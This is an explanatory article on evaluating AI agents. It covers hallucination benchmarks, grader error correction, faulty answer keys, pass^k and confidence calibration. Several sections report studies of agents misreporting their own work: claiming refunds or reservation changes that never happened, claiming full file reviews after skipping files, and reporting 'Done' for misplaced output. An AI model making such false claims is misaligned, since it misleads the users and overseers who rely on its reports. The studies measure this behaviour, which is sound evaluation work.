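In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the steps of research agents, which repeatedly plan a search, run it and summarise the results before writing a report. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, released in January 2026, has 100 queries. They took 75 from three existing benchmarks, keeping the ones on which two other agents hallucinated most. They made the other 25 by altering details such as dates in answerable questions until no answer existed.

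The researchers split each agent's work into individual claims and planned steps. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it, and as misattributed if the cited source didn't support it but another retrieved source did. They also measured how much of the user's request the agent never addressed, and how many planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination. A neglect score from 0 to 1 is higher when an agent ignores relevant evidence it has already found.

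| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Neglect of evidence | Parts of request ignored | Steps relying on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

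Between 22% and 32% of each agent's claims were fabricated or misattributed. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary requests, since Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose queries that cause hallucinations. The researchers could check only the steps that providers of commercial agents display. Grok has no planning scores because its website doesn't show its planning.

Few planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination, but the researchers also traced links between claims. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. This suggests that early mistakes spread but doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred many of the links from whether one false claim followed logically from another. An agent could have made both mistakes separately.

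Fifty of the 100 queries have a short answer that is right or wrong, and 25 of those are the unanswerable ones. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall score, 40%, because it rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions, but it got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini's agent got 12% of the answerable questions right and rejected none of the unanswerable ones, while OpenAI's scored 28% on both. These scores are slightly inflated because each agent had two attempts at every question and needed only one correct answer.

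### Claims of work that the agent didn't do

Advani measured how often agents report success after failing. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it. The data came from 9,876 attempts at τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 failed attempts, 616 (35.6%) ended with a false claim of success, or 6.2% of all attempts. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% to 79% across models.

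The rate of false success claims also varied by subject. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the customer can also operate the system and check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may deter false claims, but acknowledges that the result would have to be repeated in other settings where the customer can check. Telecom troubleshooting may also differ from refunds in other ways that affect the rate.

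On AppWorld, a test in which agents use apps for email, shopping and payments, agents recorded success in 75.8% of failed attempts. That figure excludes attempts in which the agent recorded neither success nor failure, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are old.

For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a more recent study, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models as agents on five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any. The researchers used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened, and leniently counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else.

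Agents left out at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The table shows what they reported in those runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
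| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs, had misleading reports. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of the twelve models, but usually by not mentioning the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports, 59%, when omissions were also counted.

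The agents' false claims about files they had skipped hid real failures. Agents that made these claims missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Even if a good reviewer doesn't need to open every file, that wouldn't excuse false claims about the skipped ones.

Developers now also look for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. They also cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. This figure is a share of misalignment episodes, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

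False reports can be hard to spot because much of the work is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had created a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update used a branch in the contributor's own copy. Checking the test results wouldn't have caught this, so the evaluator has to define the correct final state by what the user asked for, including where the result should go.

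Agents can also finish a job without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and act in an environment. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of them it never reported finishing and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal without reporting it only four times.

### Unusable output and MultiNet

For an agent, unusable output includes commands that the system can't carry out, such as six numbers for a robot arm that needs seven. Counting these separately from wrong actions matters because the consequences differ. A garbled cancellation request usually changes nothing, but a well-formed one with the wrong booking number can cancel another customer's booking.

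Wrong actions and unusable ones also need different remedies. Say two models each get 50 of 100 actions right. The first model gets the remaining 50 wrong, so it needs to make better choices. The second gets 10 wrong and produces 40 that nobody can use. It is right in 50 of its 60 usable actions, or 83%, and might improve a lot with stricter formatting.

*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compares three models on MultiNet v1.0, a benchmark from December 2025 that covers several of a generalist model's uses. GPT-5 is a general model for text and images, pi-0 is a robot-control model, and Magma is a generalist trained on language, images and actions. None received extra training for the test.

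| Kind of work | GPT-5 | Pi-0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about everyday physics, 3D scenes and robot videos | Most exact matches | Almost none | In between; often gave coordinates |
| Choosing the right label for an object | Best score | Gibberish | Often gave coordinates |
| Calling functions over several turns | 37.38%, from a public leaderboard | Almost none | In between |
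| Choosing moves for two cooks in the game Overcooked | Low score | Low score; mostly repeated two moves | Low score; sometimes gave coordinates |
| Predicting a robot's next movement | Lowest relative error | Considerably higher | Considerably higher, especially for a four-legged robot |

Pi-0 gave unusable output on more than 90% of the language and image tasks, often repeating the fragment "increa". Its developers built it from PaliGemma, a model that could write, but disconnected the part that produces text. To test pi-0's language, Guruprasad and colleagues put its weights into a copy of PaliGemma that still had that part. They conclude that robot training destroyed pi-0's ability to produce language. That is the most likely explanation, but the text-producing part had never trained with the altered weights, so the mismatch alone could have garbled the output. Briefly retraining that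 part would have helped show how much knowledge was left.

Magma often gave coordinates when the task required a different type of output. The researchers think it confused these tasks with its training on marking positions in screenshots and videos. In Overcooked, pi-0 kept choosing the same two moves whatever was happening in the game. Those moves were valid, so counting unusable outputs would not have revealed the problem.

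### Comparing errors in different units

For robot control, MultiNet compares each movement a model predicts with the recorded one. The numerical size of the error depends on the units. The same error in a joint's angle is 0.1 radians or 5.7 degrees, and neither number can be compared with an error of 2 newtons in a gripper's force.

The benchmark therefore divides the model's error by that of a simple baseline, which ignores the camera and the instructions and always predicts the average movement from the training data:

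relative error = Σ |predicted − recorded| / Σ |training average − recorded|

If the baseline is off by 0.2 radians on average and the model by 0.1, the model's relative error is 0.5, and the ratio is the same in degrees. If the baseline for a gripper's force is off by 1.6 newtons and the model by 2, the relative error is 1.25, so the model did worse than a baseline that uses no input.

This makes datasets easier to compare, but it doesn't completely solve the problem of units. The formula adds up the errors for all parts of one robot before dividing, so a part whose movements are recorded in larger numbers counts for more. The average can also hide rare but violent mistakes, so the benchmark measures the largest errors separately.

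MultiNet assigns unusable output the baseline's error, so a model that produced nothing usable would have a relative error of 1. It would score better than a model whose movements were all valid but slightly less accurate than the baseline. Reports should therefore always give the percentage of unusable outputs next to the relative error.

GPT-5's first place in robot control is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. For movements without a verbal description, its prompt included the minimum, maximum and mean values from the training data, so GPT-5 could have matched the baseline on those movements by repeating the mean, without understanding the robot. Magma got similar help only for the four-legged robot, and it had to write that robot's 12 joint positions as text because its robot-control component couldn't produce that many.

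The paper also describes a second, much easier baseline, based on the full range of each movement, and doesn't make clear which baseline its charts use. The supplement to the same team's later paper, *Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?* (2026), defines only the average-movement baseline.

Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that current models fail to generalise meaningfully across these kinds of work. Three models, one of each type, are too few to support such a broad claim, and all three are now old. The team also didn't run GPT-5 on function calling, so its 37.38% comes from someone else's set-up. The robot test compares movements with a recording and doesn't check whether the robot completes the task. A robot could therefore score badly for picking up the cup by a different route, or score well even if it drops the cup, as long as it follows the recording closely.

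## Checking the graders and the answer keys

People judged the assistant's outputs. Few evaluators can pay people to read many thousands of answers, so most large tests use another model as the grader. That grader also makes mistakes, and it may make more in one use than in another, so a gap between the error rates for captions and short answers could come partly from the grader. Tests that compare outputs with an answer key have a similar problem, because some keys are wrong.

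### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Its detection rate, or *sensitivity*, is the share of wrong outputs that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake, and its *specificity* is one minus that rate. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

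Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The paper estimates the share of right answers instead of wrong ones, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in its version.

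Suppose the assistant's error rates of 15% for captions and 6% for short answers had come from a grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, instead of from people. The corrected rates would be (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 13.3%, for captions and (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1.3%, for short answers. The correction raises the ratio of the caption error rate to the short-answer error rate from 2.5 to 10, mostly because false alarms make up nearly five of the six percentage points flagged among short answers.

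This grader overstates any true error rate below 20% and understates any above it. If it flagged 3% of the outputs in one use, the formula would give an error rate of −2.7%. An error rate can't be negative, so either chance lowered the flagged rate or the grader's false alarm rate in that use is below 5%.

The example also assumes the grader is equally good at both uses. If it caught only half the errors in captions and wrongly flagged 2% of correct ones, the same 15% would correspond to a true error rate of about 27%.

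### The cost in precision

The correction removes a bias but widens the margin of error, because the evaluator has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human judgements. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, which looks like this when written for error rates:

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + e²s(1 − s)/w + (1 − e)²c(1 − c)/r] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the fraction of n outputs that the grader flags, e is the corrected error rate, s is the grader's sensitivity and c is its specificity. People have checked the grader on w wrong outputs and r correct ones.

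Say the grader flagged 6% of 5,000 short answers, and people had checked its verdicts on 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The corrected error rate of 1.3% would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points, almost all from uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Checking 1,000 correct answers instead of 100 would reduce the margin to about 2 points. When errors are rare, most of the checking should therefore go to correct answers. By Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the checks, the best mix here is about one wrong answer for every eight correct ones.

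Ignoring the grader's mistakes is still worse than correcting for them. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognised 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, using 1,000 test items and 200 human-checked ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the usual 95% interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

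An evaluator who has human judgements could also skip the grader and estimate the error rate from them directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate, assuming the grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs. By their formula, a grader that is right less than about 85% of the time never improves on the same number of human judgements alone. One that is right 95% of the time does so only when the true error rate is between about 6.3% and 93.7%. The assistant's error rates for short answers and document answers, 6% and 3%, are both below that range. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to improve on human judgements alone. A model grader was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

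### Correcting with a human-checked sample

A simpler correction subtracts the grader's average overcount on a sample that people have also checked, and doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the grader flags 12% of 5,000 outputs. On a further 300 outputs, drawn at random from the same requests, it flags 13% and people find errors in 9%. The grader's rate is four percentage points too high on this sample, so the evaluator subtracts four points from 12% and estimates an error rate of 8%.

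This is a simple case of the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and better predictions make the intervals narrower. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to evaluation and includes a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the grader:

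estimate = λ × grader's rate on the 5,000 + (people's rate on the 300 − λ × grader's rate on the 300)

With λ = 1, this gives 8%. With λ = 0, the grader has no effect and the estimate is the 9% that people found. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the grader is biased, but the choice of λ affects the margin of error. The next table shows this for two graders that each flag 39 of the 300 outputs, when 27 of the 300 are wrong.

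| Grader | People alone (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 24 errors, with 15 false alarms | ±3.2 points | ±2.9 | ±2.3 |
| Catches 13 errors, with 26 false alarms | ±3.2 points | ±4.2 | ±3.1 |

The best λ is about 0.57 for the good grader and 0.26 for the poor one. Trusting the poor grader fully is worse than not using it. With the best λ, the good grader is worth about 270 extra human judgements, which is useful but far fewer than the 5,000 outputs it graded.

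The two corrections need different things to stay the same between the human-checked outputs and the rest. Subtracting the difference works if people check a random sample of the outputs being tested, but it can fail badly if the checked outputs come from somewhere else. For example, the earlier grader, with its 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, might be checked on a set built for testing graders, in which half of the outputs are wrong. It would flag 42.5% of that set, 7.5 points too few. Adding 7.5 points to the 6% it flagged among short answers would give an error rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 1.3%.

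The first correction still works in this case, as Lee and colleagues point out, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the human-checked set as on the outputs being evaluated. That is a strong assumption when the set was built from another model's outputs, since a better model may make subtler errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one human-checked set between models is risky for this reason, and that small sets can make the corrected estimates unstable. Evaluators who can draw a random sample from each use should do so and apply the second correction, with λ chosen on a small pilot sample.

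### How graders vary between tasks

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven hallucination detectors on six kinds of text. The benchmark combines 6,461 examples from six existing datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated words. Five of the detectors mark words, and the other two judge whole sentences.

The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for three of the detectors that mark words. The first is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on human-labelled data from RAGTruth, one of the six datasets. PsiloQA was trained on synthetic data, and GPT-5-mini was given only a prompt.

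| Task | RAGTruth model | PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 0.865 | 0.072 | 0.603 |
| Describing structured data | 0.654 | 0.089 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.495 |
| Translation | 0.398 | 0.216 | 0.435 |
| Open questions | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.525 |

The RAGTruth model had the highest average F1 across tasks, 0.518 against 0.498 for GPT-5-mini, but its lead comes from the tasks it was trained on. An evaluator who tested it only on questions about supplied texts would greatly overestimate how well it checks open questions. GPT-5-mini is more consistent across tasks, though its recall still averaged 36% on one summary dataset and 94% on one set of open questions. Turning off its reasoning lowered its average F1 to 0.425.

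Scores differ between tasks partly because hallucinations are more common in some tasks than in others. The scores are averages over examples, and a detector apparently gets full marks on a clean example if it flags nothing. It can therefore score well on a task with few hallucinations mostly by flagging little. PsiloQA, by contrast, flags far too much in tasks where hallucinations are rare. They appear in 96% of its training examples.

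The human labels vary as well. Annotators marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries as hallucinated, 15.4% in FaithBench's and 46.6% in a third dataset's. All three figures are for summaries, so the kind of task can't explain the difference. The annotators followed different rules, and the third dataset's summaries come from systems that predate modern language models. Comparing error rates between uses would be just as misleading if the annotators for each use had followed different standards.

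### When the human judges disagree

GPT-5-mini missed about a quarter of the 10,066 passages people had marked. Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, review these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to bad labels. If that were right, and the labels on the passages GPT-5-mini did find were sound, its detection rate would be nearly 90% instead of 75%. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's judgments, and a model may agree too readily with another model's reading of a text.

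Both corrections treat human judgements as the truth. If a grader notices an invented detail that the human judge overlooked, it gets a false alarm instead of a catch. Having two people judge the same outputs separately shows how common such problems are, but the share of outputs on which they agree can be misleading. Two people who each marked a random 5% of answers as wrong would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

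κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two careless judges would have a kappa of zero. A perfect match would give 1.

Careful people can disagree about which test tasks are faulty. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) and, independently, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*) sorted the same 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test, into sound and faulty. They agreed on 41. Chance alone would produce agreement on about half, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.64. Agreement can be much closer when the questions have definite answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*) compared their relabelling of 100 school mathematics questions with another team's, and the two differed on only one.

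### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues found 24 of the 50 airline tasks faulty, and Kirgis and colleagues found 25. Of those 25, nine required the agent to break the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task with a wrong answer key in τ-bench's successor. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and say how much their other upcoming flights cost. The agent makes every database change correctly and answers $708, the total for the remaining flights ($402 and $306). The answer key lists $1,628 because it includes the flights the customer wanted cancelled, so the agent fails the task.

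Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models and measured pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of five runs. Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled the average, from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been only about 1.6%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the 26 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues considered sound. The agents were more accurate on these than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results much better. Faulty answer keys can make an agent look badly overconfident. An agent that solves all 50 tasks and says each time that it is 90% sure is slightly underconfident, but if 24 keys wrongly fail it, it scores only 52%. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that fails a faulty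 task every time already counts as consistent.

These audits probably make the agents look slightly better than they are. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that agents almost never passed, and their instructions to the models that helped with the audit covered only failed runs. A faulty answer key can also result in a pass for an agent that did the wrong thing, and a search through failed runs can't find that error. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 tasks, five of which Kirgis and colleagues consider faulty.

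Other agent benchmarks have similar faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five of them and found that 15.3% were undeserved, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Some occurred because WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers, and others because AssistantBench tasks depended on websites that no longer worked.

Not every benchmark error changes the result. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that 67 of 81 failed data-processing tasks (82.7%) contained at least one error caused by the benchmark. The agent also made mistakes in 55 of those, so only 12 of the 81 failures (about 15%) were entirely the benchmark's fault.

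### Platinum benchmarks

Errors in an answer key limit how small an error rate a test can measure. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and nobody can tell from the score whether it made real mistakes. Developers often retire a benchmark around this point because they assume that only bad questions are left. Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption by cleaning up samples from fifteen older benchmarks to create what they call "platinum" versions.

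They gave every question to several leading models and read each one that at least one model got wrong. When only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One question in SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, says that you had 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags you had, but the key gives the answer as 2.

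The next table shows the average error rate of the models they tested, calculated from the paper's counts of errors and questions.

| Test set | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| One reading-comprehension set | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Before cleaning, the models seemed to do much worse at reading comprehension than at pronouns, but afterwards they did slightly better at reading comprehension. Cleaning also reversed the order of the two mathematics sets. Anyone comparing uses with the original keys would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases. The corrected labels for POPE similarly changed which image models ranked highest.

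After the cleaning, almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every set. These were the leading models of January 2025, so current ones may do better. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key, so the true number of faulty questions is probably higher. Reading a random sample of the questions on which every model matched the key would give a rough idea of how many they missed.

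### Validating a grader for each use

An evaluator should test the grader separately in every use where it will replace people:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the use. Two people judge each one separately, following the written definition of an error and without seeing the grader's verdict. Record their agreement and kappa before they settle their differences.
2. Use part of the sample to improve the grader's instructions and the rest to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend keeping these apart, because a grader will look too good on the examples that shaped its instructions.
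3. If the use has an answer key, read every item on which a strong model disagrees with it, along with a random sample of the rest. Models can find the suspects, but people should decide. When GPT-5 audited the airline tasks, it found 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty but also flagged 12 others.
4. Correct the grader's error rate and publish it with the uncorrected rate, the margin of error and the number of outputs that people checked. If the margin is no narrower than it would be with people's judgements alone, there is no reason to use the grader.
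5. Repeat the check after any change to the grader, its instructions or settings, or the model being tested.

When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so people can also judge extra outputs that the grader flagged. The evaluator then has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their size. Suppose that a grader flags 500 of 5,000 outputs, and people judge 200 flagged outputs and 200 unflagged ones. They find errors in 120 of the flagged outputs (60%) and 4 of the unflagged ones (2%). Applying those rates to all 5,000 outputs gives about 300 errors among the flagged outputs and 90 among the unflagged ones. The grader therefore catches about 77% of errors, and the overall error rate is 7.8%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would put the detection rate at 120 of 124, or 97%.

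The first sample could be the assistant's outputs that people have already judged. The 500 short answers include 30 wrong ones. If a grader caught 24 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The estimate would be even rougher for the 400 document answers, which include only 12 wrong ones.

The 60 medication answers contain no errors, so they can show whether a grader flags correct answers as wrong, but not whether it would detect a wrong dose. A pharmacist could write some false answers to test this, although invented mistakes may be easier to detect than the assistant's own. Until there are enough real errors to test a grader on, people should keep judging the medication answers.

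## Testing repeated runs, rewording and stated confidence

The evaluator ran the assistant once on each test item. This is enough to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, but not to show whether it fails on the same requests every time. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%. But if someone runs every task five times, A will on average succeed in all five runs on only 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵), and B on 90%.

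B is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. A has a one in ten chance of failing a task today even if it did the same task correctly yesterday.

The assistant failed 20 of 100 tool tasks, which leaves the same question open. If those 20 always fail and the other 80 always succeed, pass^5 (the probability of succeeding in all five runs, averaged over tasks) is 80%. If every task has an 80% chance of success, pass^5 is only 33%. The medication result is uncertain in a similar way. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run, but about a 41% chance of making at least one error in five runs.

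### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

*τ-bench* introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time. The evaluator runs each task n times, counts the successes, c, and calculates:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. If a task succeeds in four of five runs and k is 3, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain only successful runs, so the estimate is 40%. The evaluator averages these estimates over all tasks.

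The simpler method of raising each task's observed success rate to the power k gives estimates that are too high. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, pass^5 is about 3%, but evaluators who ran it five times and used this method would get 11% on average. More runs shrink the difference. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times. Raising the average success rate over all tasks to the power k is a different mistake, which would give model B 59% instead of 90%.

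The formula is right on average over many tasks, but it can be far off for any one of them. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and estimates the chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is about 17%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also points out that when an agent succeeds in every run of a task, the estimated standard error can be zero even if the true success rate is below 100%.

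The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@5 reverses the order of the two models. A scores 99.999%, because it is so unlikely to fail five times in a row, while B still scores 90%. This measure suits work where a good attempt is easy to identify, such as code with unit tests. It doesn't suit cases where a user gets one answer and can't check it, or where an agent has already sent a refund to the wrong card.

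The two measures can differ widely even with three runs. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted one group of 48 tasks three times each. It solved 26 tasks (54.2%) at least once, but only 15 (31.2%) all three times.

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that they often aren't. Five runs within the same minute may all hit the same overloaded server, so it is better to spread them out over time.

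### When the runs agree on a wrong answer

Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong, so answers also need to be checked against a reference. Gato gave two answers when asked for the capital of France, but if it had named Marseille every time, its runs would have agreed perfectly. On another group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task.

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton, measure *outcome consistency*, which for each task is

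(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails gets full marks. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and reading files, the least accurate of the 15 agents they tested answered only 12.9% correctly. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its outcome consistency was 0.84, and no agent scored higher.

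At the other extreme, an agent whose results were coin flips would still average 0.2 over five runs, because chance produces some lopsided splits. A score of 0.6 is therefore less impressive than it would be if random results averaged zero.

The study's February 2026 preprint had a mistake in this measure. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the results, the old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with an even split. The revised version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, corrects this, and its consistency scores aren't comparable with the preprint's.

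The test set-up can also cause consistent failures. While auditing their software, the Princeton team found that a missing import had made the agent fail on every Excel file. Anyone looking only at the scores would have mistaken this for a stable weakness in the model.

### Rewording, format changes and tool faults

Users don't repeat a request word for word, so the evaluator should vary it. Rabanser and colleagues ran three such tests. In each, they divided the accuracy after a change by the original accuracy and capped the result at 1.

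For the first test, GPT-4o rewrote every request five times in the style of a hurried user. A question about the population of France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The second test changed the format of the data that the agent receives without changing its content. The field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". The third test made some of the agent's tools fail, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors.

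A person should read the reworded requests before anyone uses them. In one of the paper's examples, which comes from a stronger setting than the one behind its main results, a traveller's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which could mean hand luggage. If an agent given the reworded request booked no checked bags, its score would overstate how much it had misunderstood.

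Averaged over the study's two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Only two did so when the wording changed, and the scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than changes in wording.

The fault test may have been easier. Each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault, but the paper's pseudocode retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. If the software follows the pseudocode, only 10.5% of faults reach the agent, which is about 2% of all calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see an error in roughly one task in five. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents recover well from faults.

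Because the ratio is capped, chance drops in accuracy count but chance rises don't, so even an agent unaffected by wording will tend to score slightly below 1. The ratio also doesn't change if rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others. Comparing pairs of runs on the same task is more informative. If results differ in 12% of pairs with identical wording and 15% of pairs with different wording, the wording probably matters little and the agent is mostly inconsistent regardless of wording.

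### Testing stated confidence

An erratic model is less of a problem if its stated confidence shows users which answers to doubt. To test this, the evaluator asks the model how confident it is in each answer and compares that confidence with whether the answer was correct. The penalties for wrong answers described earlier also rely on the model's ability to identify doubtful answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It says that it is 90% confident in five of the answers and 60% confident in the rest.

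| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points | 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points | 1.40 |

The *calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row, which is 15 points here. When the confidence values are more varied, the evaluator first sorts the answers into bins. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten bins of equal width.

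*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting each tie as half. The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and the wrong answer in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The score, which statisticians call AUROC, is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

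The *Brier score* combines the two. For each answer, the evaluator squares the difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The average over the ten answers is 2.25/10, or 0.225. Lower is better, but Princeton subtracts the score from 1, giving 0.775, so that higher is better.

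A second model might give 60% confidence for all ten answers and also get six right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check, so its discrimination is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's.

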